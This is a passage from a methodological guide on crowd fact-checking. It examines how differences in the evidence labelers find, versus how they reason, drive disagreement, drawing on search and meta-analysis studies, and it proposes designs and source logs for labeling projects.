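This step is a correlation, as Aslett and colleagues acknowledge. They randomly assigned people to search, but not which results people saw. The results depended partly on what people typed, and people with less digital skill were more likely to paste in the headline. The analysis adjusts for the article, age, education, income, gender and whether the article suited the person's politics, but people who get poor results may be more credulous in ways these factors don't capture.

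An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half the participants are careless and half are careful. Without searching, the careless half believe a false article 40 percent of the time and the careful half 20 percent, so the control group averages 30 percent. Suppose also that searching raises everyone's belief by 10 percentage points whatever they find, and that all the careless people and none of the careful ones get poor results. Searchers with poor results then believe the article 50 percent of the time, 20 points above the control group, while those with good results match the control group at 30 percent. These data would look much like the real ones, even though the quality of the search results had no effect.

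The experiment shows that telling people to search raised belief in these articles, and that people who looked up false articles saw worse results than people who looked up true ones. Low-quality results remain a likely explanation for the increase in belief, but only an experiment that assigns results at random could show that better results would remove it.

### Which results a labeler opens

A results page may contain both report A and a news story about correction B. If one labeler opens the first link and another opens the fourth, they get different evidence from the same search. The fifth study provides little evidence about this choice because its analysis of quality uses the ten results Google displayed, regardless of which ones people read.

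The systematic reviews offer an indirect comparison. Of the 35 studies that appeared in only one review, the other team had found and rejected 20. The Cochrane team rejected one after reading its summary because it judged that reducing children's exposure to smoke was not a main aim of the study, but Rosen and Suhami point out that the study's introduction explicitly lists that aim. Most of the other rejections had firmer reasons, such as the children's ages or the lack of a relevant measurement. In all 20 cases, though, both teams had found the study, and a judgment about its relevance decided whether each team included it.

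### When to stop

It is rarely obvious when a search is complete. An early edition of Cochrane's handbook said a systematic review should identify all relevant studies. In later editions, the standard is as many as possible "within resource limits". In the tobacco smoke reviews, the Cochrane team went on to check the references of every study it included and to look for unpublished reports, while the Tel Aviv team checked the references of only some studies and did not look for unpublished ones.

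Labelers who search longer don't necessarily agree more. Suppose everyone reads report A and then runs the same number of further searches, each with a 50 percent chance of finding correction B. As before, 90 percent of those who have read only report A say "true", compared with 20 percent of those who have read both documents.

| Further searches | Share who find correction B | Share saying "true" | Evidence-path noise |
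|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 0.123 |
| 2 | 75% | 38% | 0.092 |
| 3 | 88% | 29% | 0.054 |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 0.029 |

With no further searches, everyone has the same evidence and misses the correction. After one more search, half the labelers have found it, which produces the most evidence-path noise possible with these two evidence sets. The noise falls only as nearly everyone finds the correction. Raising a study's time limit from five minutes to ten could therefore increase disagreement even though the verdicts improve. Real labelers would probably find the correction more slowly than in the table, because a labeler's second query tends to resemble her first and return many of the same pages.

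### What a search that finds nothing means

A labeler who looks for a correction and finds none has learned something, but how much depends on how likely her search was to find one. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the department corrected the job figures. If her search would find an existing correction three times out of four, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to about 6 percent:

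(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) = 0.059

If her search would find it just one time in ten, the chance falls only to 18 percent. Two labelers who get the same empty result can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions, because one trusts her own search more than the other trusts hers.

The absence of a fact-check is especially weak evidence that a story is true. Aslett and colleagues note that most false narratives never get fact-checked, and that fact-checks often appear days or weeks late. Their instructions may also have affected what participants did when a search turned up nothing they trusted, because they then had to look for evidence from a source they did not trust. Someone who would otherwise have treated the lack of reliable coverage as a warning might instead have found a page that supported the story. The team found similar effects with other wordings in an additional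 experiment, so this instruction probably does not explain the whole result.

The two tobacco smoke teams also treated missing information differently. The Tel Aviv team left out six studies that lacked figures it needed to combine results statistically. The Cochrane team, which summarized its studies in words, included all six.

A labeler who searched for a correction and found none has different evidence from one who never searched, even if both have only report A. If we listed only their documents, any resulting difference in their verdicts would look like reasoning noise, as it would with remembered facts.

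### Whom a labeler can ask

Someone checking the governor's claim might call a statistician at the labor department, who would know about correction B, or the governor's press office, which might not mention it. Evidence can also depend on who replies. The Tel Aviv team left out one trial it had planned to include because the trial's authors did not send the data it needed.

Very little direct evidence shows which expert a researcher happens to reach, or how often a different expert would have changed the verdict. Studies of parallel expert panels test only how much the advice depends on who gives it. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested the RAND–UCLA appropriateness method, in which panels of experts rate from 1 to 9 how appropriate a medical procedure is for various kinds of patient. They set up three panels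 for coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three for hysterectomy. Each panel had nine members from several disciplines, chosen at random from experts nominated by specialty societies. The three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios independently.

Panels that use this method normally receive a literature review before they rate. The members therefore probably had much the same published evidence, as well as the same facts about the patients, but their clinical experience differed.

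| Question | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three panels |
|---|---|---|
| Is coronary revascularization inappropriate? | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Is coronary revascularization necessary? | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

The first row shows why agreement alone can mislead. The panels agreed 95 percent of the time, but the kappa of 0.52 implies that they would have agreed about 90 percent by chance, because they rated few scenarios as inappropriate. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of procedures classed as inappropriate varied by 100 percent between panels, and the share classed as necessary varied by 20 percent.

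A labeler who asks one expert should expect more variation than one who averages the ratings of nine. If the nine rate independently, the standard deviation of their average is a third of that of a single rating. Labelers also ask people they know, people who are easy to find and people who answer, rather than choosing experts at random from a list of nominees. Any of these groups may lean toward a particular view.

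### Whether different studies lead to different conclusions

The two tobacco smoke reviews reached different conclusions. The Cochrane team counted 14 studies out of 57 with a statistically significant benefit and wrote that the programs' effectiveness had not been clearly demonstrated. The Tel Aviv team combined the results of its 30 studies and called the programs "moderately beneficial". It found a small benefit in parents' reports, but no clear effect in biological measures of the children's exposure.

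To check whether the 35 studies that only one team included explained the disagreement, Rosen and Suhami added to each review the studies that its team had missed. Only one of those missed by the Tel Aviv team might have qualified for its review, and adding it changed the main estimate of benefit from 1.12 to 1.13, where 1 means no effect. Adding every candidate to the Cochrane review raised the share of studies with a significant benefit from 25 to 26 percent. Rosen and Suhami concluded that the teams had probably disagreed because they combined results differently. Counting significant results can miss a small benefit that many studies share, because each study may be too small to detect it alone. The check did not cover the 19 studies that the Tel Aviv team had found and rejected, so the difference in scope may also have contributed.

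A larger comparison found many conflicts but could not trace their causes. In *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic*, Useem, Brennan and colleagues (2015) matched 40 pairs of meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of several trials. Each pair covered the same heart or blood-vessel treatment and the same outcome. Only 129 of the 344 included trials appeared in both members of a pair. Two analyses of statins before surgery used the same eight trials, while two analyses of mechanical chest compression had no trials in common.

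Fifteen of the 40 pairs had conflicting results. In seven, only one analysis was statistically significant. In five, the estimated effects were in opposite directions, and in three, one effect was more than twice the size of the other. Some of these conflicts may have arisen because the analyses included different trials, but paired analyses could also be up to five years apart and use different statistical methods. The analyses from outside Cochrane reported larger effects on average, which suggests that the conflicts reflect a consistent difference in method as well as luck in finding trials.

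Two other studies compared original meta-analyses with repeated work, though neither isolated the effect of the search. Hamilton and colleagues had researchers redo the main meta-analysis from each of their ten reviews without knowing the original result. Only one replication differed from the original in direction or statistical significance. But the researchers worked from the articles the original reviewers had found, so the exercise tested how they selected studies, extracted data and calculated results. Hamilton and colleagues also describe earlier work by Ford and colleagues on 16 meta-analyses of treatments for irritable bowel syndrome. The original reviewers had missed 22 eligible trials, wrongly included 35 and made 80 errors in extracting data. Together, these mistakes reversed the statistical significance of four of the 16 meta-analyses.

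There is plenty of material for better comparisons. *A Case Study of Discordant Overlapping Meta-Analyses* cites a sample of 2010 meta-analyses of randomized trials, 67 percent of which covered the same topic as at least one other meta-analysis. By 2012 there had been 21 meta-analyses on vitamin D supplements and fractures, and the 21st found only 14 relevant trials.

### Chance differences and systematic ones

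Some differences in evidence are accidental. For example, the Cochrane review included a study that turned up in a search on another topic. Other differences would recur if the same people repeated their research, because they come from habits, skills, beliefs or the search engine. Averaging many verdicts removes the effects of accidental differences but not those of recurring ones.

One labeler's recorded verdict on the governor's claim has a standard deviation of 0.46, the square root of the total variance of 0.214. The average of 100 independent labelers has a standard deviation of 0.046. But that average is around 0.69, and it would be 0.20 if everyone had seen correction B. Adding labelers can't close this gap if they all use a search engine that ranks the correction too low for most of them to notice. Giving every labeler the same links can create a similar error, which *Choosing whether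 labelers search alone or work from shared evidence* discusses.

Partisan wording would make judgments differ between groups. Suppose half the labelers support the governor and search for her "record job growth", and only 10 percent of them find correction B. The other half oppose her and search for "false job claims", and 50 percent of them find it. Overall, 30 percent of labelers still find the correction and 69 percent still say "true", but the share saying "true" is 83 percent among supporters and 55 percent among opponents. A project that recruits only supporters will get close to 83 percent however many it recruits. The gap between the groups accounts for 0.020 of the 0.103 in the evidence term, or about a fifth, and the rest comes from luck within each group.

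The evidence for partisan searching is weaker than the idea's popularity might suggest. In the fifth study by Aslett and colleagues, people whose politics matched a false article were slightly more likely to see unreliable results, by 3.7 percentage points for each standard deviation of political match, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. There was clearer evidence that people with less digital skill pasted headlines into their searches more often, by 3.4 points for each standard deviation drop in skill. A project that balances its labelers by party can still have this problem if most of them search in the same unskilled way.

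## Choosing whether labelers search alone or work from shared evidence

A project that collects researched judgments can change how much they vary because of differences in the evidence labelers find. It can prohibit research, let labelers search alone, give them a fixed set of evidence, show them links that earlier labelers found, or have them search alone and then share what they found.

| Design | Evidence-path noise | Reasoning noise | Main cost |
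|---|---|---|---|
| No research | None | All the variance, including guesses and remembered facts | Verdicts ignore everything research would have turned up |
| Independent search | Kept | Kept | Research time for every labeler |
| Fixed packet | Hidden, because everyone gets the same documents | Kept | Someone has to compile the packet |
| Links pooled from earlier labelers | Mostly hidden | Kept | One group has to search before another can read |
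| Independent search, then sharing | Kept in the first verdict, reduced in the second | Kept in both | Two verdicts from every labeler |

Suppose that people who do no research on the governor's claim split evenly between "true" and "false". The variance is then 0.25, all of it reasoning noise, since nobody has found any evidence. Independent search gives the earlier figure of 0.214. A packet with both report A and correction B gives 0.16, and a packet with only report A gives 0.09, the least disagreement of the four cases.

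The table uses the word "hidden" because the choice of documents still matters when labelers share a packet. If someone else had compiled the packet and included the correction, most of the verdicts would have changed, but data from a single packet can't show this.

### Three designs tried on the same articles

The best comparison of these designs comes from Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for or reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments*. They had workers on Mechanical Turk rate news articles from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). Facebook's software had flagged just over half the articles as worth fact-checking. The rest were popular articles from the same five groups of websites that Aslett and colleagues used. The team collected ratings for 374 articles but analyzed only 368, because six had gone offline before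 the study's journalists could rate them.

The team randomly assigned each worker to one of three conditions:

- No research: workers opened the article and rated it.
- Independent search: workers also looked for evidence, then submitted their search terms and a link to the best evidence they found.
- Shared links: workers did no searching, but opened links from the independent searchers and picked the one with the best evidence.

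In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article. Four journalists also rated the articles after doing their own research. To score a panel of a given size, the team drew workers at random, averaged their ratings of each article and correlated the averages with one journalist's ratings. They scored panels of journalists the same way, against a journalist outside the panel. The figures below come from the first version of the paper, *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* (2021).

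| | No research | Independent search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per article | $0.50 | $1 | $1 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, political articles from Facebook | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The same, other articles from Facebook | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| The same, popular articles | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | about 15 | more than 54 |

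Whether shared links or independent search worked better depended on the number of workers per article. The team repeated the scoring on 500 random resamplings of the articles. With one worker, shared links predicted the journalist's judgment better in 71.5 percent of the samples. With five, independent search did better in 98.4 percent. The appendix to the final version by Resnick and colleagues shows that independent search was already ahead with two workers.

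### Why shared links can help one labeler and hurt a panel

Resnick and colleagues suggest that independent search draws a little more information from each person, but also more noise. Averaging removes much of that noise. If everyone has read the same links, however, they may all make the same mistake, which averaging can't remove.

The governor's claim shows how this can produce the reversal. Suppose a project prepares one packet for each of many similar claims, and 45 percent of the packets include the correction. A packet is then better than a typical labeler's own search, which finds the correction 30 percent of the time. Among labelers who have read both documents, 20 percent say "true", so take 0.20 as the target. The expected squared distance between the target and the share of a panel of k labelers who say "true" is:

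- Independent search: (0.69 − 0.20)² + 0.214/k = 0.240 + 0.214/k
- Shared packet: 0.55 × (0.90 − 0.20)² + 0.122/k = 0.270 + 0.122/k

The 0.122 is the reasoning noise averaged over the two kinds of packet.

| Labelers per claim | Error with independent search | Error with a shared packet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.391 |
| 3 | 0.311 | 0.310 |
| 5 | 0.283 | 0.294 |
| 18 | 0.252 | 0.276 |

A single labeler does better with the packet, because it is more likely than her own search to turn up the correction. With four or more labelers, independent search does better. A large panel of independent searchers almost always includes some who found the correction, and their "false" verdicts pull the average down to about 0.69 on every claim. With packets, the average is near 0.20 on 45 percent of claims and near 0.90 on the other 55 percent, and squaring the errors gives those large misses extra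 weight.

The result depends on the quality of the packets. They would do better than independent search at every panel size if more than 51 percent of them included the correction, and worse at every size if fewer than 30 percent did. In this simple model, then, a reversal like the one Resnick and colleagues found means the shared links were only somewhat better than one person's search.

The usefulness of disagreement is a general result. Atwell and Twyman (2023), in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, explain it with an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

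error of the average = average individual error − variance of the individual answers

All three terms are squared. Evidence that makes each person more accurate can make the panel's average less accurate, if it reduces the variance by more than it reduces the average individual error. Giving everyone only report A is worse still. Compared with independent search, it raises the average individual error from 0.454 to 0.58 and lowers the variance from 0.214 to 0.09. The error of a very large panel's average therefore rises from 0.24 to 0.49, even though its members agree more.

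A project may be able to keep some of the variety by offering labelers a menu of evidence. Atwell and Twyman ran two experiments in which people could consult decision aids, which were short presentations of relevant information or ways to interpret it. In one, 947 people predicted a monthly US inflation figure before its release, and in the other, 1,198 people estimated the number of candies in a bowl. In both, crowds whose members chose their own aids were more accurate than crowds whose members were given the same aids at random. Most people did not pick the best aids, but the crowds did better because people picked different aids and so made different errors. However, the researchers designed these menus, and a menu of links that all repeat report A would not have this benefit.

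### How searching can reduce disagreement

Workers in both research conditions agreed more with each other than workers who did no research, even though independent search gives people different evidence. In the research conditions, more articles had a consensus at one end of the scale and fewer ratings fell in the middle.

Resnick and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between articles rather than between people rating the same article. It was highest with shared links. The evidence that independent search increases agreement is weaker, because in the final version of the paper the correlation for independent search falls just inside the confidence interval for no research. The correlation can rise either because people agree more about each article or because their average ratings of different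 articles move further apart. Finding out whether search reduced disagreement about a typical article therefore also requires calculating the variance within each article.

This is probably because people who do no research fill the gap with guesses, political loyalties and whatever they remember. Research replaces some of this with evidence, and much of it is the same for everyone. On the governor's claim, independent search adds 0.103 of evidence-path noise but cuts reasoning noise from 0.25 to 0.111, so the total falls. Whether this happens depends on the claim. If everyone already believed the governor, there would be no disagreement to remove, and the correction would create some.

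The correlations between liberals and conservatives support this explanation. Research raised the correlation most on political articles, where party loyalty would affect a quick judgment most, and barely changed it on popular articles. On the political articles, searching alone brought the two groups about as close together as the shared links did, even though the team had deliberately included links from both liberals and conservatives. Some of the increase may reflect less random variation in each group's average.

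Aslett and colleagues found that searching raised belief in false articles. This can be consistent with these results because the two teams measured different things. A correlation depends on how people rate articles relative to each other, so it would stay the same if searching made every article seem equally more believable. In the fifth study by Aslett and colleagues, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, and this widening gap would improve a correlation. So search can help a project rank articles by how misleading they are and still lead more people to believe a particular false one.

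### Reasons to be cautious about the experiment

The independent searchers faced stricter selection. Before rating any articles, workers had to pass a quiz on their instructions, and more people failed the quiz on the longer instructions for independent search. Those who passed may have been more careful or more skilled than the workers in the other conditions, which could also have contributed to the reversal. Skilled workers with varied evidence might seem unimpressive individually but very good on average, and correlated errors in the other group would produce the same pattern. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a study to separate the effect of selection from that of the task.

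The experiment also tested only one way of sharing evidence. The team chose links partly by their popularity among the searchers, and popular links tend to be easy to find. For the governor's claim, more people would submit report A than correction B, so a project that showed only the most popular link would usually leave out the correction. A packet that kept every link, or one that a skilled researcher compiled, might have done better with large panels.

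Using journalists' judgments as the benchmark could also have favored independent search. The journalists did their own searches through the same interface as the independent searchers, so both groups may have found the same misleading pages and made the same mistakes. The journalists also agreed with one another only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.65 between pairs, so a labeler who matched them was not necessarily right.

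The political makeup of a panel mattered too. About seven liberals who searched alone predicted a journalist's judgments as well as three other journalists did, while 18 conservatives predicted them less well than two other journalists did. The conservatives may have been less accurate, or the journalists may have shared the liberals' assumptions, but the correlations can't show which.

Whether research saves money depends on the quality a project needs. Resnick and colleagues estimated that matching one journalist would take eleven workers without research, at a cost of $5.50, or four workers with either kind of research, at a cost of $4. But the number without research in their own results is 7.69, and eight workers at 50 cents each would also cost $4. Research has a clearer advantage at higher quality. A panel of 54 workers without research would cost $27 per article and still not match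 two journalists, while 16 independent searchers would cost $16 and match three. Reviewing shared links cost the same $1 per rating as searching independently, and someone had to find the links first.

### What labelers miss when the packet is fixed

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a paper on detecting unsupported statements by language models, shows how often a reasonable packet of evidence can be insufficient. A model answered 20 questions from a collection of 1,479 news articles, and the researchers split its answers into 560 claims. Four paid annotators checked whether the articles supported each claim, but to keep the workload manageable, they saw only the nine or ten articles about the relevant news story. One of the researchers checked the same claims with access to the whole collection.

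The small packets were enough for 87 percent of the claims. For the other 13 percent, the researcher needed articles that the annotators didn't have. All four annotators could have agreed on such a claim and still been wrong about what the collection showed, so measuring their agreement would not have revealed the error. The researchers found these claims only because one person had looked outside the packets.

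The annotators also disagreed with one another, although they all had the same articles. Agreement among all five people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure covers all the claims but excludes the researcher's own labels on the 13 percent that needed other articles. Alpha was 0.68 for claims that nobody had marked as uncertain and 0.38 for claims that at least one person had. Some of the disagreements were mistakes, while others were reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the articles. Giving labelers a shared packet of evidence may therefore not eliminate disagreement.

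The instructions also changed the question by telling annotators to ignore outside knowledge and not to settle conflicts between articles by deciding which was more trustworthy. That makes sense for checking whether a model stuck to its sources. But someone checking whether the governor's claim is true has to decide whether to trust her press office, so a packet with these instructions would remove part of the judgment the project is meant to collect.

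### Searching alone first and sharing afterward

Resnick and colleagues suspected that the best procedure would combine independent search with links from other people, especially people with different politics. They did not test this combination, but the example of the governor's claim shows why it could work. If five people search independently, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one finds the correction (1 − 0.7⁵). If everyone then reads everything the panel found and gives a second verdict, the expected error falls from 0.283 to 0.112. This best case assumes that the labelers who found the correction share it and that the others read it carefully.

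Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016) note in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* that most earlier tests found no dramatic advantage for groups that shared information before answering. They expect sharing to help little when everybody already has the same evidence, as when people guess the number of beans in a jar, or when nobody knows much, and to help most when each person has a different piece of the answer. For one test question, they asked students how many stations the Chicago 'L' train system has, assuming that students who rode different lines could combine what they knew.

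In the most extreme case, no labeler alone has enough evidence to reach the right answer. Suppose the governor had claimed that she added more jobs than her predecessor. One labeler finds a correction to her figures and another finds a correction to his, but it takes both to show that the claim is false. Everyone who searched alone might say "true", and averaging their verdicts would not help. The original claim about monthly gains is easier to judge, because one labeler who finds correction B can show it to the rest.

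It also matters whether labelers share their reasons or only their verdicts. *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation* describes an experiment in which people saw their group's ratings. In groups that mixed liberals and conservatives, 68.5 percent of ratings were correct, compared with 64.0 percent when people rated independently. In groups whose members had similar politics, seeing the ratings made people less accurate on false messages. Sharing reasons may be safer. In *Thinking together*, group discussion improved people's recognition of fake news, while more time to reflect alone did not, though this was a single study. A project considering discussion should also compare it with averaging the same people's private verdicts, which is cheaper and already removes some of their errors.

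A project can measure how much independent researchers disagree only if labelers record a verdict before they see anyone else's evidence. Verdicts recorded after labelers share evidence have correlated errors, so a hundred of them contain much less independent information than a hundred recorded before sharing.

When labelers already share much of their evidence, it may help to ask each of them for both their own judgment and their estimate of the average judgment others will give, as *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes. A labeler who has found correction B might say "false" but expect most people to say "true", which suggests that she knows something others don't. The proposed method uses such gaps to separate private information from shared information before combining the two, but it can't recover a document that nobody found.

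### Matching the design to the purpose

If a project can collect only one verdict per claim, shared evidence is usually the better choice, as long as the packet is better than what one person would find alone. But the advantage in the experiment was modest and disappeared with a second worker. It would make sense to spend some of the budget looking for documents that contradict the claim, since a single labeler has nobody to correct her.

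If a project will average about five or more verdicts, its labelers should search independently, and it should recruit people with different politics and search habits. In an article from the University of Michigan School of Information, Resnick similarly says that crowdworkers' judgments may be a reasonable substitute when a panel of journalists is too expensive, but only if the workers do some searching first. If the project can pay for a second round, it can share the links labelers found and keep the verdicts from both rounds.

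A project that aims to measure the variance in verdicts needs both methods on the same claims. It can measure the total variance with independent search and the part that comes from reasoning with shared evidence. *Finding out whether a disagreement came from evidence or from reasoning* explains how to combine them. Verdicts from independent search are also the right training data for a model that predicts what people conclude after their own research, because verdicts from shared evidence would train it to predict how people respond to evidence they might never have found.

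High agreement is a poor way to judge any of these choices. A project that chose between packets for the governor's claim based on how much labelers agreed would pick the one without the correction.

When labelers work from shared evidence, adding more of them may soon do little to bring the panel's average closer to the verdicts of experts who did their own research. In that case the labelers probably share an error, and the project should look for missing documents before paying for more verdicts. When labelers search alone, disagreement that vanishes as soon as they see one another's links suggests that the project recorded gaps in their searches instead of the considered views it wanted.

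The most direct way to check evidence packets is to have someone who has not seen them research a random sample of the claims without restrictions. If that person keeps finding documents that would change the verdicts, the packets need to be improved, even if the labelers agree closely.

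## Recording what each labeler consulted

To tell how much labelers disagree because they found different evidence and how much because they reasoned differently, a project needs a source log, which records the queries each labeler ran and the pages and people they consulted. The project has to collect the log during the research, because labelers soon forget what they opened and search results change from month to month.

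### What to put in the log

Software such as a browser extension can record some fields automatically. The labeler fills in the others with a click or a few words.

| Field | What to store | Recorded by | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A first verdict, and anything she remembers about the claim | Labeler | How much did research change the verdict? |
| Queries | Exact words, in order, with times | Software | Did labelers look for different things? |
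| Results shown | Titles, addresses and preview text, with rank | Software | Was the key document on the screen? |
| Pages opened | Address, time of opening, seconds in view | Software | Which documents did she have? |
| Page copies | Each page as it looked at that moment | Software | Did two labelers see the same version? |
| AI answers | Her question, the full answer and its sources | Software | Did she read the sources or only a summary? |
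| Passages relied on | Highlighted sentences or table cells | Labeler | Did labelers take the same facts from a page? |
| People consulted | Role, what they said, and who never replied | Labeler | Could a different expert have changed the verdict? |
| Failed searches | What she hoped to find, and how likely the search was to find it | Labeler | How much did she learn from finding nothing? |
| Running verdict | Her probability after each main source | Labeler | Which source changed her mind? |
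| Reason for stopping | One choice from a short list, such as "settled" or "out of time" | Labeler | Did she stop by choice? |

A list of the pages a labeler consulted can't show that a search failed. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), Mechanical Turk workers rated 60 claims about COVID-19, and some guessed after finding nothing relevant. Unless the log includes the failed search, such a guess looks like any other researched judgment.

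Recording why each labeler stopped searching helps show how much of the evidence term comes from decisions to stop and how much comes from luck. The queries show who kept searching, but only the labeler can say whether she stopped because report A convinced her or because she ran out of time.

### Two logs for the governor's claim

These invented logs belong to one labeler who finds only report A and another who also finds correction B.

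| | First labeler | Second labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% likely true; remembers nothing relevant | 55%; knows that departments revise job figures |
| First query | "governor added jobs every month" | The same |
| Results shown | 1: governor's press release; 2: report A; 7: news story about correction B | The same |
| Pages opened | Press release (15 seconds), report A (2 minutes) | Report A (3 minutes) |
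| Passage relied on | Table of twelve monthly gains | The same |
| Running verdict | 92% | 80% |
| Second query | None | "governor job losses"; finds only opinion pieces |
| Failed search | None | Hoped to find a month with losses; gave the search a one in four chance |
| Third query | None | "state job figures revised" |
| Results shown | None | 1: news story about correction B; 4: correction B |
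| Pages opened | None | News story (1 minute), correction B (4 minutes) |
| Passage relied on | None | Two months changed from gains to losses |
| Running verdict | 92% | 25% after the news story, 8% after correction B |
| People consulted | None | Labor department statistician, by phone: the corrected figures are final |
| AI answers | None | None |
| Final verdict | True | False |
| Link submitted | Report A | Correction B |
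| Reason for stopping | Official figures settle it | The department corrected its own figures |

If the project had kept only the verdicts and links, he would appear to have read one document and she another. The logs show that both read report A and relied on the same table. They also show that his search returned the news story in seventh place, so he missed the correction. An instruction to read further down the page might have helped him more than a better search engine. The logs can't show whether he saw the headline and ignored it or never scrolled that far.

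### Sources cited and sources seen

The second labeler submitted a link to correction B, but most of the change in her verdict came earlier, when she read the news story. Labelers cite the sources they offer as evidence, but any source they opened may have affected their verdict. People often cite the most official page they found, or the one that was easiest to find again.

Several crowd studies collected a cited source for every verdict. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), Roitero, Soprano and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Workers searched with an engine the team had built on Microsoft's Bing and gave the address of a page that justified their rating. The engine hid the websites that held the experts' verdicts on these statements so that workers could not copy them. The team logged every query,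 page choice and click on a rating.

Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, used the same statements with a stricter rule. Workers could proceed only if the web address they gave appeared in the results from the team's search engine. But they entered their rating before the address, so a worker could decide from memory and then look for a page that agreed, or do the research on Google in another tab and find an acceptable link later. The recorded address therefore can't show that the page influenced the rating.

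The COVID-19 study also required a written explanation of at least 15 words. In 54 percent of the explanations, workers had copied text from the page they cited, which is good evidence that they had opened it. The other 46 percent don't show whether workers opened the page. About 40 percent of workers cited the first result, which could mean that it was the best page or that it was the quickest to submit.

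Some links had nothing to do with the claim. The researchers repeated the COVID-19 study with new workers in each of the next three months, then examined judgments of 24 statements that workers kept getting wrong. In May, 27 of the 186 judgments they classified had an irrelevant link and no real explanation, compared with 166 of 220 in August. One worker linked to a Wikipedia page defining the word "truthfulness". A project that requires a link therefore still has to check whether workers used it.

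Even when a labeler cites a relevant link, the verdict may contradict it. Some workers cited a fact-check that called a statement false, and sometimes wrote in their explanation that it was false, but still rated it true. The researchers think these workers probably misunderstood the question and rated the statement true because the politician really had made it.

### What existing protocols leave out

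The guidelines for *Factcheck-Bench* required more detail about evidence than the crowd studies did. Annotators had to record all their queries and mark the ones that found the most relevant evidence. For each piece of evidence, they noted the query, the address, whether the source was reliable, and whether that piece alone was enough to verify the claim. The last detail is especially useful for the governor's claim, because it would distinguish correction B, which settles the claim, from an article that only casts doubt on the figures.

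The team found the whole annotation process too slow to do by hand, since a single response of about 400 words took more than four hours. They therefore built a tool that used machine-generated queries to retrieve about five passages for each claim. Annotators searched for themselves only when these passages weren't enough, which happened for 222 of 661 claims. About 62 percent of the supplied passages were irrelevant. Pairs of annotators also discussed their disagreements until they reached a joint answer, so the final labels can't show how much individuals differed.

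Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, had annotators check 87,026 claims against Wikipedia and highlight the sentences or table cells that supported or refuted each one. They released a log of each annotator's searches, the links clicked and the pages reached, with the seconds elapsed since the start. About a tenth of the claims went to more than one annotator. Pairs highlighted identical evidence for 42 percent of these claims, and their evidence overlapped by at least 70 percent for 74 percent of them. In 27 percent of cases, one annotator highlighted everything the other did and more.

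Highlights record only the evidence that annotators cited, so that 27 percent is not the share of cases in which one person found a document that the other missed. Aly and colleagues suggest that some annotators highlighted more than they needed, such as a second passage with the same information. The page log could help to show whether the other annotator missed the extra passage or chose not to highlight it. If she visited the page it was on, she may have read it and thought it unnecessary. Pairs with identical evidence also agreed much more often on the verdict, and *Finding out whether a disagreement came from evidence or from reasoning* covers the implications.

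| | *Factcheck-Bench* guidelines | Aly and colleagues | Roitero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | All | All | All |
| Results shown | No | No | Rank of the chosen page |
| Pages opened but not cited | No | Yes | Not reported |
| Passages relied on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes of verdict | No | No | Clicks on ratings |
| People consulted | No | No | No |
| Reason for stopping | No | No | No |

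None of the three has a place to record the people a labeler consulted, although professionals depend on such people. Soprano and colleagues report that at the Australian fact-checking service that supplied a third of the 180 statements, a researcher contacts experts about each claim and the team then discusses the verdict. The workers who rated those statements had only a search engine.

The custom engine also changed the evidence people could find by hiding the experts' verdicts. That makes sense if the goal is to compare workers with those experts, but ordinary people who research a political claim often find PolitiFact. The filter also did not remove all fact-checks. In the COVID-19 study, about 12 percent of the links workers chose led to Snopes, another fact-checking website. A project meant to predict ordinary research should leave the search results unfiltered and use the log to identify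 labelers who found an existing verdict.

Newer work records more. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes a tool for checking articles based on data that stores 25 types of timestamped event, including conversations with a chatbot. At the end, users give a verdict, rate their confidence from 1 to 7 and rank the tools that helped them. The ranking comes closer than a single link to showing what influenced them, but it covers tools instead of documents and relies on memory. *LISP* (2026) offers a dataset of interactions and a search platform with built-in logging, which could save a project from writing its own software.

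Researchers can also use good logs to answer questions that the original study did not address. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalyzed 765 queries about misleading articles from the fifth study by Aslett and colleagues. Later queries in a session tended to return slightly more reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.15. The analysis needed the order of the queries and the results of each one, so it could not include the other four studies, which had no query logs.

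### Changing pages and copied stories

The labor department could replace the figures in report A with the corrected ones and keep the same web address. Two labelers' logs would then list the same page, even though one labeler saw twelve gains and the other saw ten gains and two losses. Saving a copy of the page when each labeler opens it prevents this confusion.

Results pages need saving too. In the COVID-19 study, some workers pasted the claim itself into the search engine, so the researchers could compare results for identical queries. On average, two workers searching in the same month shared 64 percent of the websites in their top ten results, while two searching in different months shared 42 percent. Aly and colleagues avoided the problem by using a fixed copy of Wikipedia from December 2020, but a fixed copy can't include later corrections.

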